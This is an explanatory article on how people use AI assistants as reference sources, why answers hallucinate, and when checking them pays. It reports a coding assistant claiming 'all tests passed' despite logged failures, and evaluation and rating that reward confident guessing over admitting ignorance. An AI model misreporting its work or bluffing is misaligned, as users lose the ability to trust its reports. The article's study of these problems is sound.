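# Using an AI assistant to look up facts and terms, and how far its answers can be relied on

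## What do people look up with an assistant, and where do the answers come from?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are conversational products built on language models, which are programs that compute what text is likely to follow a given text. People use assistants to write, translate and program. They also use them as earlier generations used a dictionary or an encyclopedia, to find out what a word means, what something is called, or whether a statement is true. The answer arrives within seconds in fluent prose, and usually nobody has written or checked it beforehand.

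A person drafting an inspection report on a warehouse might need the correct name for a loose metal strip that covers the gap between the two halves of a double door. They ask an assistant, which replies that the strip is called an astragal, and they put the word in the report. The answer is right, but they could not have told this from the answer itself, and they would have used a wrong word just as readily.

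This is a reference question, meaning that the person wants a fact, a definition or a term, and will then believe it or use it. If the same person had asked the assistant to rewrite the paragraph about the door, that would have been a task request, meaning that they wanted the assistant to produce something.

### Five kinds of reference question

In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at a university in the northeastern United States, a total of 10,536 messages over one academic year. They sorted 1,882 messages by hand and had a language model label the rest. Information seeking was the largest category, and the published examples cover five kinds of reference question.

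In the most familiar kind of lookup, someone asks what a term means. One student typed "what is a multiplexer", and another typed "what is scraping in auditing". The second question is a good example of why people turn to an assistant for this, because "scraping" is an ordinary word and the student wanted its meaning in auditing.

In a reverse lookup, the user knows the meaning but not the word. One student asked for a "word that means especially showed and showcases", and the warehouse question is another example. An alphabetical dictionary is almost useless for this because you need the word to find the entry. Roget's thesaurus, which has grouped words by idea since 1852, exists largely to get around this problem, as do picture dictionaries that label the parts of a machine or a building.

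People also ask which of two terms is right. The students mostly phrased this as a "difference between" question, for instance about data and information or disinformation and misinformation. The person in the warehouse might have hesitated between "astragal" and "mullion", an upright post between two doors. Someone who asks this way has already narrowed the choice to two words and assumes that one of them fits.

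Users also ask the assistant to confirm a definition or statement that they supply. In the student histories, one student asked "Is telemedicine an example of connected health", and another pasted in the claim that a larger standard deviation means a lower p value and put "TRUE?" in front of it.

The last group is questions about plain facts, such as "The kissing bug is a vector of which disease?" (Chagas disease). A reader could find the answers in any encyclopedia.

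These messages are hard to separate from other kinds. Ammari and colleagues filed requests for synonyms under "language use", apart from information seeking, and "Define p-value" under content generation, because the student seemed to want a sentence to hand in. Their coding is reasonable, but a tally of "information seeking" can therefore miss many of the questions people ask about words.

### How an assistant produces an answer

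A model answers from memory when it responds without searching, using only what it learned in training, though "memory" is a loose word for this.

Developers begin with a very large body of text, including web pages, books, articles and program code. They split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The model is a long series of arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 2.3 for a probability of 10% and about 0.1 for 90%. The program adjusts the parameters very slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this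 over trillions of tokens. Developers later train the model on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing the text.

If carpentry manuals and hardware catalogs often put "astragal" close to descriptions of paired doors, training adjusts the parameters so that the word is likely to follow such a description. Nobody enters a list of door parts. A term that appeared thousands of times in the training text, always in the same sense, affects the parameters much more than one that appeared twice. Anything published after the developers collected that text has no effect on them.

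When the question comes in, the software passes it to the model together with the conversation so far. The model computes probabilities for the first token of the answer. The software picks one, usually a likely one but with some element of chance, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. For a question q and an answer made of tokens w₁ to wₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

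P(w₁, …, wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each token depends on the tokens already chosen, so if the model picks the wrong noun after "the strip is called a", the explanation that follows will tend to fit that noun. Because the choice involves chance, the same question can also get different answers. Many current assistants generate working text before the answer, which often helps, but the model produces that text in the same way.

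The model produces false statements by the same process as true ones, and they look the same on the screen. A plausible, false statement that the model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. *WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a public archive of ChatGPT conversations. A user asked for a mock lawsuit, set in Ontario, about being punched in a park. ChatGPT drafted one that relied on a "Torture Act", with a chapter number in the style of Ontario's statutes. Ontario has no such act, but the model had learned the format of these references well enough to imitate it.

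An assistant can also search before it answers, either because the model triggers a search or because the user has switched on a setting that does. The model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the software copies extracts from some of them into the model's input. The model then generates its answer as before, but the probabilities now depend on the fetched text as well as on the parameters. A page that defines "astragal" makes the right word very likely even if the model learned little about it in training. The assistant usually attaches links. The same procedure can run over a company's manuals or a user's own files, and the AI summaries above ordinary search results also draw on fetched pages.

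Search helps with recent events and rare terms, and it gives the user pages to read. It can also introduce errors, because the assistant may search for the wrong thing, find a poor page, or write something the cited page doesn't say. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WildSEEK*, tested three current models on real users' questions, with and without built-in search. They found that search did not consistently improve the answers on their criteria, which covered fairness and safety as well as factual reliability.

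### What a reference book has, and what an assistant adds

Readers can find out who is responsible for a dictionary or encyclopedia entry. *Encyclopaedia Britannica* puts contributors' names to many of its articles, a dictionary names its editors and publisher, and Wikipedia's page history lists every account that has changed an article. Two colleagues who look up "astragal" in the same dictionary read the same words and can argue about them. Each entry also belongs to an edition or carries a date, so a later reader can find out what it said in 2019. A reader who spots a mistake can write to the editors or edit the Wikipedia page, and once the correction goes in, everyone who looks the word up afterwards sees it.

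An answer from memory has none of this. Users know which company runs the assistant, but nobody at the company wrote the sentence about the door strip. A colleague who types the same question may get different wording or a different term, and the company may replace the underlying model next month. A user who objects to an answer can easily get a retraction, and Ammari and colleagues quote several, such as "I apologize for the oversight in my previous response." But the retraction corrects only that conversation, and the next person to ask gets an answer from the same parameters. The company may use the complaint in later training, but that might not remove this error. An answer with search does better because the linked page may well have an author and a date, though the sentence that summarizes the page has neither.

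Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, arrived at a similar list through focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten people who had looked for information on vaccines, opioid addiction or violence by a partner. They showed participants live answers from ChatGPT and from Google's AI summaries. The differences they list from older sources include output that varies from one occasion to the next and information that readers cannot trace to its origin. They also report that the answers come in a standard, formal register that can sound authoritative, often as a list, and that participants felt a list implies an order of importance that nobody had intended. Twenty people talking about health cannot show how common these features are, but the observation about lists is easy to confirm by asking an assistant almost anything.

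An assistant makes up for some of the faults of reference books. A reference book entry has to serve every reader, so it lists all the senses of a word and leaves the reader to choose. "Astragal" can mean a strip on a door, a small rounded molding on a column or, in Scotland, the glazing bar of a window. That list is of limited help to a reader who doesn't know which sense applies. When the model's input includes the inspection report, the door strip becomes far more probable than the window bar, and the user may never learn that the other senses exist. This is mostly a gain for the user's purpose. The person in the warehouse could also ask the question without using any technical words.

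People vary in how much context they give an assistant. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied donated conversations from four countries. In a sample of the more personal ones, they found questions that included details of the user's circumstances. One user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does, which made the answer more specific than a printed drug guide could be. Context was rare in a more ordinary information-seeking setting. *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025) analyzes 4,154 prompts, of which 87 (2.1%) supplied context. Only 68 (1.6%) asked for references, which would have made up for the answers' lack of an author.

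Follow-up questions seem to be the feature that users value most. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a survey across 45 markets, 42% of those who get news from chatbots said they ask them follow-up questions. This was the most common use overall and in 33 of the markets. The student histories also contain many follow-ups, such as "write that in simpler words". A reader who does not understand a dictionary definition cannot ask for a simpler one and has to look up the words in it.

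### How much of this people do

Nobody has counted reference questions as such. Researchers have counted broader categories that contain them, and one has to work inward from there.

The best-known count of how people use an assistant is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). It draws on about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Most of the team came from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but it also included the Harvard economist David Deming. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the sample at 1.58 million messages picked at random from those conversations. Software first removed personal details. Language models then sorted each message by topic and purpose, using the preceding messages as context, and the team checked this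 sorting against human judgments on a public set of conversations. According to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School, no researcher saw what users had written. The sample covers only consumer plans, not company accounts.

According to OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages were Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing. In messages about users' jobs, however, Doing was the most common purpose, at 56%, according to the United Nations University's summary.

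The 49% covers much more than lookups. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reproduces the instructions for the classifier, which define Asking as "seeking information or advice" that leaves the user better informed or better able to decide. Questions about whether to take a job and how to train for a half marathon would both count. "Rewrite this email to make it more formal" is one of the examples of Doing.

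The topic labels give a closer estimate of how often people look things up. "Seeking Information", which covers facts about people, places and things but also products and recipes, made up 21.3% of messages. "Practical Guidance", which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health, made up 28.3%. About 90% of the messages in the first group and 70% of those in the second were Asking, so each group contributes 19 or 20 of Asking's 49 percentage points. If the Asking messages in the first group are counted as looking things up, they make up roughly two fifths of Asking and a fifth of all messages to ChatGPT. This estimate is imprecise because the first group includes recipes, which are hardly reference questions, while a student's question to a tutor-like assistant about what a multiplexer is may well be counted under Practical Guidance.

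Search Engine Journal reports that Seeking Information grew from 14% to 24% of messages within a year, and quotes the paper's statement that it "appears to be a very close substitute for web search." Users were then sending roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, so a fifth of them would be about half a billion.

Chatterji and colleagues also found that users were more satisfied with Asking than with Doing, according to both an automated measure and direct feedback. This is only weak evidence of accuracy. Someone who asks for a rewritten email can judge the result by reading it, but someone who asks for the name of a door part doesn't know the name and so can be satisfied with the wrong one. Unnoticed mistakes may even account for part of the higher satisfaction, though the data can't show whether they do.

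Other archives of conversations provide a check on the estimate of a fifth. Ceron and colleagues hand-labeled 3,077 information-seeking questions, trained classifiers on them and ran these over more than 1.8 million prompts from four collections dating from 2023 to 2025. On average, users sought information in 40% of their turns. The share was 74% in a set of prompts that about a thousand survey participants chose to donate, but only a minority in WildChat, where producing and transforming text took up 56%. They also separated factoid questions, which a single verifiable source can settle, from analytical ones, which call for comparison, judgment or instructions. "What is financial aid?" is a factoid question; "Which country provides the best financial aid?" is analytical. Definitions count as factoid, so the factoid category nearly matches the reference questions within Asking. About 60%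 of the information-seeking questions were analytical, so factoid questions made up 40% of 40%, or about 16% of all turns.

The two estimates, about a fifth and about a sixth, are based on different users, periods and definitions, and neither set of researchers was trying to measure lookup. The estimates are still close, which is some reason to trust the order of magnitude.

A factoid question can still be high-stakes. One example from the hand-labeled set is "If I am allergic to azithromycin, can I take amoxicillin?" Factoid questions outnumbered analytical ones 152 to 95 among the legal questions in that set, and were nearly as common as analytical ones among the health questions, at 363 to 397.

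It is harder to say whether the share is still growing. In 2025 OpenAI called Asking a growing category, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found it slowly shrinking in 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Asking fell by 10.6 percentage points between 449 users' first three active months and their last three, while Expressing (conversations in which people express feelings or reflections) rose by 13.7. The study's 1,252 participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan do paid online piecework and many are students, so they are not typical of users in general. The researchers also defined Expressing somewhat differently from OpenAI. Still, Seeking Information made up 22.0% of the conversations, almost the same as in the NBER study. Looking things up seems to have held steady while other uses have grown.

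Company data from 2026 fit this well enough. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which covers individual accounts up to the middle of the year, reports more than a billion ChatGPT users. Asking remains the largest category outside work, while people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing at work as outside it. Microsoft AI's *It's About Time* (2025) reports that searching for information is the most popular use of Microsoft's assistant Copilot and that requests for advice are rising.

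Surveys instead measure how many people ever use an assistant to look things up. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half (49%) use chatbots, and 42% use them to search for information. That is 86% of chatbot users, making search the most common use Pew asked about. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work. Pew did not separate looking up a definition from planning a trip, or ask how often people search, so lookups could still be a modest part of what any one person types.

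More people see AI-generated answers without opening an assistant. In the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they had. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) puts the figure at 72% for adults under 30 and 38% for those aged 65 and over.

News is a less common use. The Reuters Institute found that 10% of people across its markets use chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call AI their main source. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable, even though the chatbot's own answers have no named author.

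All these figures cover questions that people asked deliberately. Joko and colleagues took 3,000 English conversations with ChatGPT, leaving out mathematics and programming, and found that 33.5% of users' messages explicitly asked for information. They then had language models identify the factual claims in ChatGPT's replies and judge which were worth checking. Depending on the method, between 18% and 51% of the conversations contained at least one claim worth checking, or up to 76% by a looser standard. Many of these claims appeared when the user had asked for something else. For example, one person asked for a better profile for a freelancing site, and the new text included claims about what several sales programs can do.

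## How does looking something up differ from giving the assistant a task?

When people give an assistant a task, they get a product they can read, run or try out, but when they look something up, they get a belief whose truth depends on things outside the conversation. The same kind of error can therefore have very different consequences in the two cases.

Suppose a user asks for a short Python program that removes duplicates from a list of addresses, and the model writes `addresses.unique()`. The line looks reasonable because a popular data-analysis library has a function with that name, but ordinary Python lists don't have one. When the user runs the program, it stops at that line with an error message, which the user can paste into the conversation to ask for a correction.

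Suppose the assistant had given the person in the warehouse an invented term, say "leaf batten", instead of "astragal". "Leaf" and "batten" are both ordinary English words, so the spelling checker accepts them. The report goes out, and the warehouse's owner may ask three suppliers for a leaf batten before anyone suspects the term is wrong.

The programmer Willison (2025) argues in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that running code exposes an invented function at once, while a false statement in prose gets past anyone who doesn't set out to check it. He was writing for developers who had lost confidence in assistants after seeing them invent functions. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, describe a "source barrier" in answers from memory. Without a source, the user can't easily verify the answer and has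 to trust the model.

### Tasks that fail silently, and facts that are easy to check

The contrast is less clear than these examples suggest. *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, a reply to Willison, quotes his remark that the real risk in generated code is mistakes that the compiler or interpreter doesn't catch instantly, and that these happen all the time. For example, a program that calculates sales tax at the wrong rate still runs without an error.

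Invented material in code can also go unnoticed. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible programming requests, such as using a package that doesn't exist or an algorithm that breaks a known mathematical limit. They sorted the hallucinations by the earliest stage at which a programmer's tools would catch them. In 43% of cases no tool would, because the code could compile and run and was wrong only in what its comments or explanation claimed. The figure can't be applied to everyday programming, where most requests are possible, but it shows that running a program tests only part of what the assistant delivered.

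Many tasks don't have even that test. A user who asks for a translation into Finnish usually can't read Finnish, and one who asks for a summary of a long contract is trying to avoid reading the contract. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that in most tasks where an AI system advises a person, the person can't easily verify the advice, however well the system explains it.

Facts, on the other hand, are often quick to check. This is particularly true of a reverse lookup, which is hard to do but easy to verify. Once the person in the warehouse has "astragal", they can look it up in a dictionary in seconds, or search for pictures and compare them with the door. (If the dictionary doesn't list a term, that is harder to interpret, since the term may be invented or merely too specialized.)

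Lookups can be checked too, but with many tasks, people check the result simply by using it. When they ask for a program, they run it, which tests whether it works. Writing down a word they looked up doesn't test whether it is the right one, so they have to decide to check it and interrupt what they were doing.

Some people say they don't check an assistant's answers. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). One respondent explained that they use AI to be quick and that checking is "an extra step". Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes. Only 25% mentioned comparing the answer with other sources, but the question was open-ended, so others may do this without having said so.

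Another 11% said they check when something looks suspicious. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) gave similar accounts, and one said they verify answers only when they seem wrong or unclear. This works for a garbled paragraph but badly for a wrong term, which looks no stranger than the right one to someone who knows neither. Kelley and colleagues point out that users who check only when they are suspicious may miss the errors that are hard to spot.

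### Do credence goods describe the problem?

Economists classify goods by when, if ever, buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before buying, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may not know even afterwards. Darby and Karni's definition, reproduced in *Contesting Fake News* (Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer, 2023), covers qualities that "cannot be evaluated in normal use" and that take additional, costly information to assess. Their example is the removal of an appendix, which was the right treatment only if the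 organ was diseased.

On this scheme, a rewritten email is a search good, because the user can read it before sending it. A program is closer to an experience good. An unfamiliar term is a credence good, because the person in the warehouse can use "astragal" in ten reports without learning whether it is correct. But some lookups are experience goods. If an assistant says which key combination takes a screenshot, the user can check the answer by pressing the keys. The class depends on the question and on what the user does with the answer, so assistants as a whole don't belong to a single class.

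The economists' explanation of the problem fits an assistant less well than their classification does. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes sellers who know more than the customer about what the customer needs and may exploit this. A mechanic can replace an engine that needed only an adjustment, or charge for a repair that was never done. When an assistant gives a wrong answer about a door strip, the company behind it usually doesn't know that the answer is wrong, and it earns nothing extra from the error.

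This affects which remedies carry over. Separating doctors from pharmacies removes a motive to overprescribe, but it has no obvious counterpart when the problem is an honest mistake. Remedies that let the customer inspect something are more promising. Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The part proves that the mechanic replaced something, but a customer who knows nothing about cars can't tell whether it needed replacing. Similarly, a link to a source proves that a page exists, but the user still has to open it and see whether it supports the answer.

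Dulleck and Kerschbamer also note that a customer who can make the diagnosis may have no credence problem. A patient with medical training can often judge whether a proposed treatment is necessary. Similarly, a door fitter who asks an assistant for the name of the strip will immediately see whether the answer is right.

### Checking by recognition

The door fitter's case is common, because people often ask for words they already know. Psychologists call the extreme form the tip-of-the-tongue state. In experiments by Roger Brown and David McNeill in 1966, participants heard a definition and tried to produce the word. Those who felt they were about to remember it could often report something about it, such as its first letter or number of syllables. *Before the Word* (2026), which compares this state with naming failures in language models, gives the usual interpretation that the person has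 identified the target word but cannot fully retrieve its form.

Someone in this state can check the assistant's answer themselves, because they recognize the right word when they see it and usually notice a wrong one. Any fragment they remember helps. A user who is sure the word has three syllables and starts with "a" will not accept "mullion". Many requests for synonyms work this way, including the one from the student who wanted a word for "especially showed".

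Recognizing a word confirms that it exists and is probably the one the user was trying to recall, but the user may have been trying to recall the wrong word. A person who once heard both "astragal" and "mullion" from a builder may find either familiar. The user may also misremember the thing itself. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (2026), which reports on a test of search systems for people who can't recall the name of a film or a place, lists false memories among the usual features of such requests.

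Users have no such check on a term they have just learned. Someone who has never heard of either term may even find "leaf batten" more convincing than "astragal", because its familiar words suggest part of a door. The less a user knows about a subject, the more an assistant's vocabulary can help them, but the less able they are to notice when it is wrong.

### Lookups inside tasks

Looking something up is often part of a larger task. A user may stop in the middle of some work to ask how to do the next step, and trying that step may then expose a wrong answer. In the experiment in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), people asked for help with office software, and ChatGPT directed one participant to a "Zigzag" menu option that didn't exist. The missing option was a clear sign of error, yet the participant went on trusting the assistant. Fourteen of the 16 participants assumed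 that the other assistant in the study was correct because its answers were well formatted. The study is small and predates current models, but it shows that people can overlook a check that takes no extra effort.

Doing a task also tests only the facts the task depends on. If an assistant recommends a function for sorting a list and adds that a particular person invented the method in 1959, running the program tests the function but doesn't check who invented the method or when.

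A harder case is when the assistant adds facts nobody asked for, like the claims about sales programs in the freelancer's profile. The user reads the text for tone and length and may not notice that it also makes factual claims. The phrasing of the request may matter too. In tests by Dasu and colleagues, models hallucinated 21 percentage points more often when the same impossible request was phrased as routine work rather than as a question.

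Checking a few of a text's claims gives limited assurance that the text is accurate. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model a reviewer who can check only a fixed number of claims. They find that the longer the text, the less it means when the reviewer finds no errors, especially if errors are rare. If exactly one claim is false, a reader who checks three at random has a 30% chance of finding it among ten claims, but only a 7.5% chance among forty. Checking every claim is expensive compared with generating the text, even when software does the checking. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), which measured the work of verifying AI-written misinformation, two cheap models each produced an article for about 0.1 cents, while verifying it with an automated fact-checker cost over 20 cents.

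An agent (an assistant that carries out steps by itself) may act on what it has looked up without anyone seeing the answer. The best-studied example is the installation of software packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five recent models on about 40,000 programming prompts each and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned did not exist. Installing such a package normally fails visibly. But anyone can register an unclaimed name, and the installation then succeeds and runs whatever code the new owner has put there. Outsiders registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, one of them with malware. If a coding agent does the installing, as *PackMonitor* (2026) warns, the attacker's code may run in the agent's own environment before a person has read the name.

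An agent can also check its own work, for example by quickly comparing a package name with the public registry. But the user often receives a report on the work, and must again decide whether to believe it. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (2026) opens with a coding assistant that reports "all tests passed" when its log records two failures. In this case, the user can check the claim by opening the log.

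### When is a check worth its cost?

Nobody can check everything, and a simple calculation shows when it pays. Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, L the time an uncaught error costs, and c the time a check takes. If the check always finds an error and correcting it takes no time, checking pays when

p × L > c

Suppose an error wastes 60 minutes and a check takes 1. At an error rate of 5%, a user who doesn't check loses an average of 3 minutes per answer, so checking is worthwhile. At 1%, they lose 0.6 minutes, and checking takes more time than it saves. The break-even rate is 1 in 60, or about 1.7%. If the check finds only half the errors, that rate rises to about 3.3%. For a mistake that wastes a 40-hour week, a one-minute check is worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.04%.

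A more accurate assistant can therefore leave more mistakes in a user's reports. At a 5% error rate, the user checks every answer and lets no errors through. When the rate falls to 1%, the same user sensibly stops checking, and one answer in a hundred goes into their work uncorrected. They are still better off overall, because they lose 0.6 minutes per answer instead of 1.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies a similar model to longer drafts, where the chance of finding a defect rises with the time spent looking. If a defect takes an average of 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it escapes, checking saves time overall when the error rate is above about 0.85%. A worker who knows the true error rate checks worse drafts for longer, so defects escape at that same 0.85% however bad the drafts are. A better AI model therefore mainly saves time. Faster checking reduces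 the number of escaped errors, which is an argument for answers that come with a precise source.

The error rate, p, is hard to know. A user would need 179 correct answers in a row, on questions of similar difficulty, to be 95% confident that it was below 1 in 60. In Lijo's example, overestimating the model's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. A worker who thinks the model is ten times more reliable than it is can lose 33.5 minutes per task, against 7 for one who thinks it is ten times less reliable. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking briefs that contained nine financial figures. When told an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The test covered only one model with explicit instructions, and people may behave differently.

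The formula also leaves out whose time is lost. The inspector saves the minute by skipping the check, but the warehouse owner spends the hour calling suppliers. Even so, skipping a check isn't always a mistake. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) notes that one can't say people rely on a system too much without first defining how much checking would be best.

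### Why a good rating is weak evidence

Assistants usually let users rate an answer, and ChatGPT's users, as Chatterji and colleagues found, were happier with Asking than with Doing. A rating is evidence of truth only to the extent that true answers get better ratings than false ones. Take 100 answers, 90 of them right, and suppose that users approve of 80% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, because they can seldom tell the difference. They approve of 72 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so an approved answer is right 91% of the time, barely more than the 90% one would have assumed without any rating. If users could test the answers and approved of only 10% of the wrong ones, the figure would be 99%. (The percentages are invented for illustration.)

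Timing makes this worse, since people tend to rate an answer when they read it, before a supplier writes back to ask what a leaf batten is. They may also be rating something other than accuracy. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), an experiment with 285 US adults, the style of financial advice and its source label affected how people judged the advice. Those judgments were closely tied to how good they thought the advice was and, through that, to their trust. Developers use ratings in training, so an error that raters can't see may earn the model as much reward as the correct answer.

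## Why does an assistant guess when it does not know?

An assistant's tendency to guess starts with how developers train and score the model behind it, and raters who can't spot an error may later reward it. In November 2025, researchers asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none said "I don't know" or asked where the user had seen the letters.

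The example comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a paper in *Nature* that explains why models make such guesses. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, makes some errors unavoidable. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but the tests developers use to compare their models reward guessing. An earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), makes the same argument and discusses some objections at more length. Three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI.

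### Why true training text still leads to errors

Training text contains falsehoods, and models repeat some of them. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would make errors even if every statement in the text were true.

Their proof compares generating true statements with recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| plausible falsehoods, a probability above 1/|E| counts as a verdict of "valid" and anything lower as "false". With |V| as the number of valid statements, the theorem says:

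error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in the test − |V|/|E| − δ

A model that does badly on the test must therefore also generate falsehoods. The factor of 2 arises because each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the model misjudges it only if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Each misjudged falsehood therefore adds at least twice as much to the generated errors as to the test errors.

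The last term, δ, measures calibration at this one threshold. It is the gap between how often the model generates statements with a probability above 1/|E| and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if there were a gap, the training program could reduce its penalty by scaling all those probabilities up or down.

The number of errors to expect then depends on how hard it is to tell true statements from false ones. Spelling follows patterns, so models seldom misspell words. Counting the letters in a word also follows a rule, but a model that receives text as tokens is poorly suited to it. Birthdays follow no pattern. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

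### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific lower bound. Let N be the number of training examples and m the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. Let s, the singleton rate, be the share of examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

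If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The formula behind this estimate includes correction terms that lower the minimum more when there are fewer examples. With perfect calibration, the minimum is 18% for 100 million examples but less than 8% for one million.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data matters to the bound because it estimates how often a question will concern a fact that never appeared. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 animals in a naturalist's notebook belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about 20%. The bound doesn't mean that the model will get the facts it saw once wrong, since it may have memorized all of them. The proof, in the supplement to the *Nature* paper,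 uses the fact that a model's output can't depend on answers that weren't in its training data. If the birthdays missing from that data were picked at random after training had finished, the model would do no better than chance on them.

The bound needs several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors.
- Each question has a single right answer, written in only one way.
- The right answers are random and unrelated to one another.
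- Questions come up as often in use as they did in training.
- The model is well calibrated, so δ is small.

Real training text doesn't meet most of these assumptions. Kalai and colleagues argue that false statements and varied wording would only raise the error rate. Patterns can lower it, however, and names for things are less random than birthdays. "Door sweep", for example, more or less describes what the part does. But nobody could work out "astragal" from the shape of the strip, and a model that never learned the word can only build something plausible from words it has learned, such as "leaf batten".

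*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miao and Kearns, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. Hallucinations rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once. Miao and Kearns also gave extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training text, which made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations. This supports the theorem's link between calibration and hallucination, though the simulations were far simpler than the training of a commercial assistant.

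The bound also does not explain some known errors. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet invented references are a well-known kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

### How grading rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers could train the model to decline questions it can't answer. But most of the tests they use give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's blog post about the preprint, gives the example of guessing someone's birthday at random, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

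Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The grading instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, while "I don't know" might get only 3 or 4 for being unhelpful.

Which of two OpenAI models scores higher on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, depends on the scoring rule. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, measured over all questions, but it was right on only 21% of the questions it answered, against 43% for GPT-5-mini. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, the scores per hundred questions would be about −5 for GPT-5-mini and −56 for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's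 lower accuracy also had little to do with a lack of knowledge, since it came out slightly ahead, at 21.8% to 20.2%, when the researchers told both models to make their best guess.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes two ways this scoring can affect assistants. Developers may use test-like questions as a training reward, which directly teaches the model to guess. Or they may use the scores only to choose which finished model to release, which favors models that already guess. The paper also notes that the incentive is strongest in multiple-choice tests. A blind guess among four options scores a quarter of a point on average, while one at an open question scores almost nothing unless the model has some relevant information.

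This does not prove that test scores caused the guessing in any particular assistant, and OpenAI wrote in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A developer who ignored every public test could still end up with a model that guesses because, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes, the people who rate answers for training often prefer fluent, confident ones to hedged ones.

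### What a penalty for errors changes

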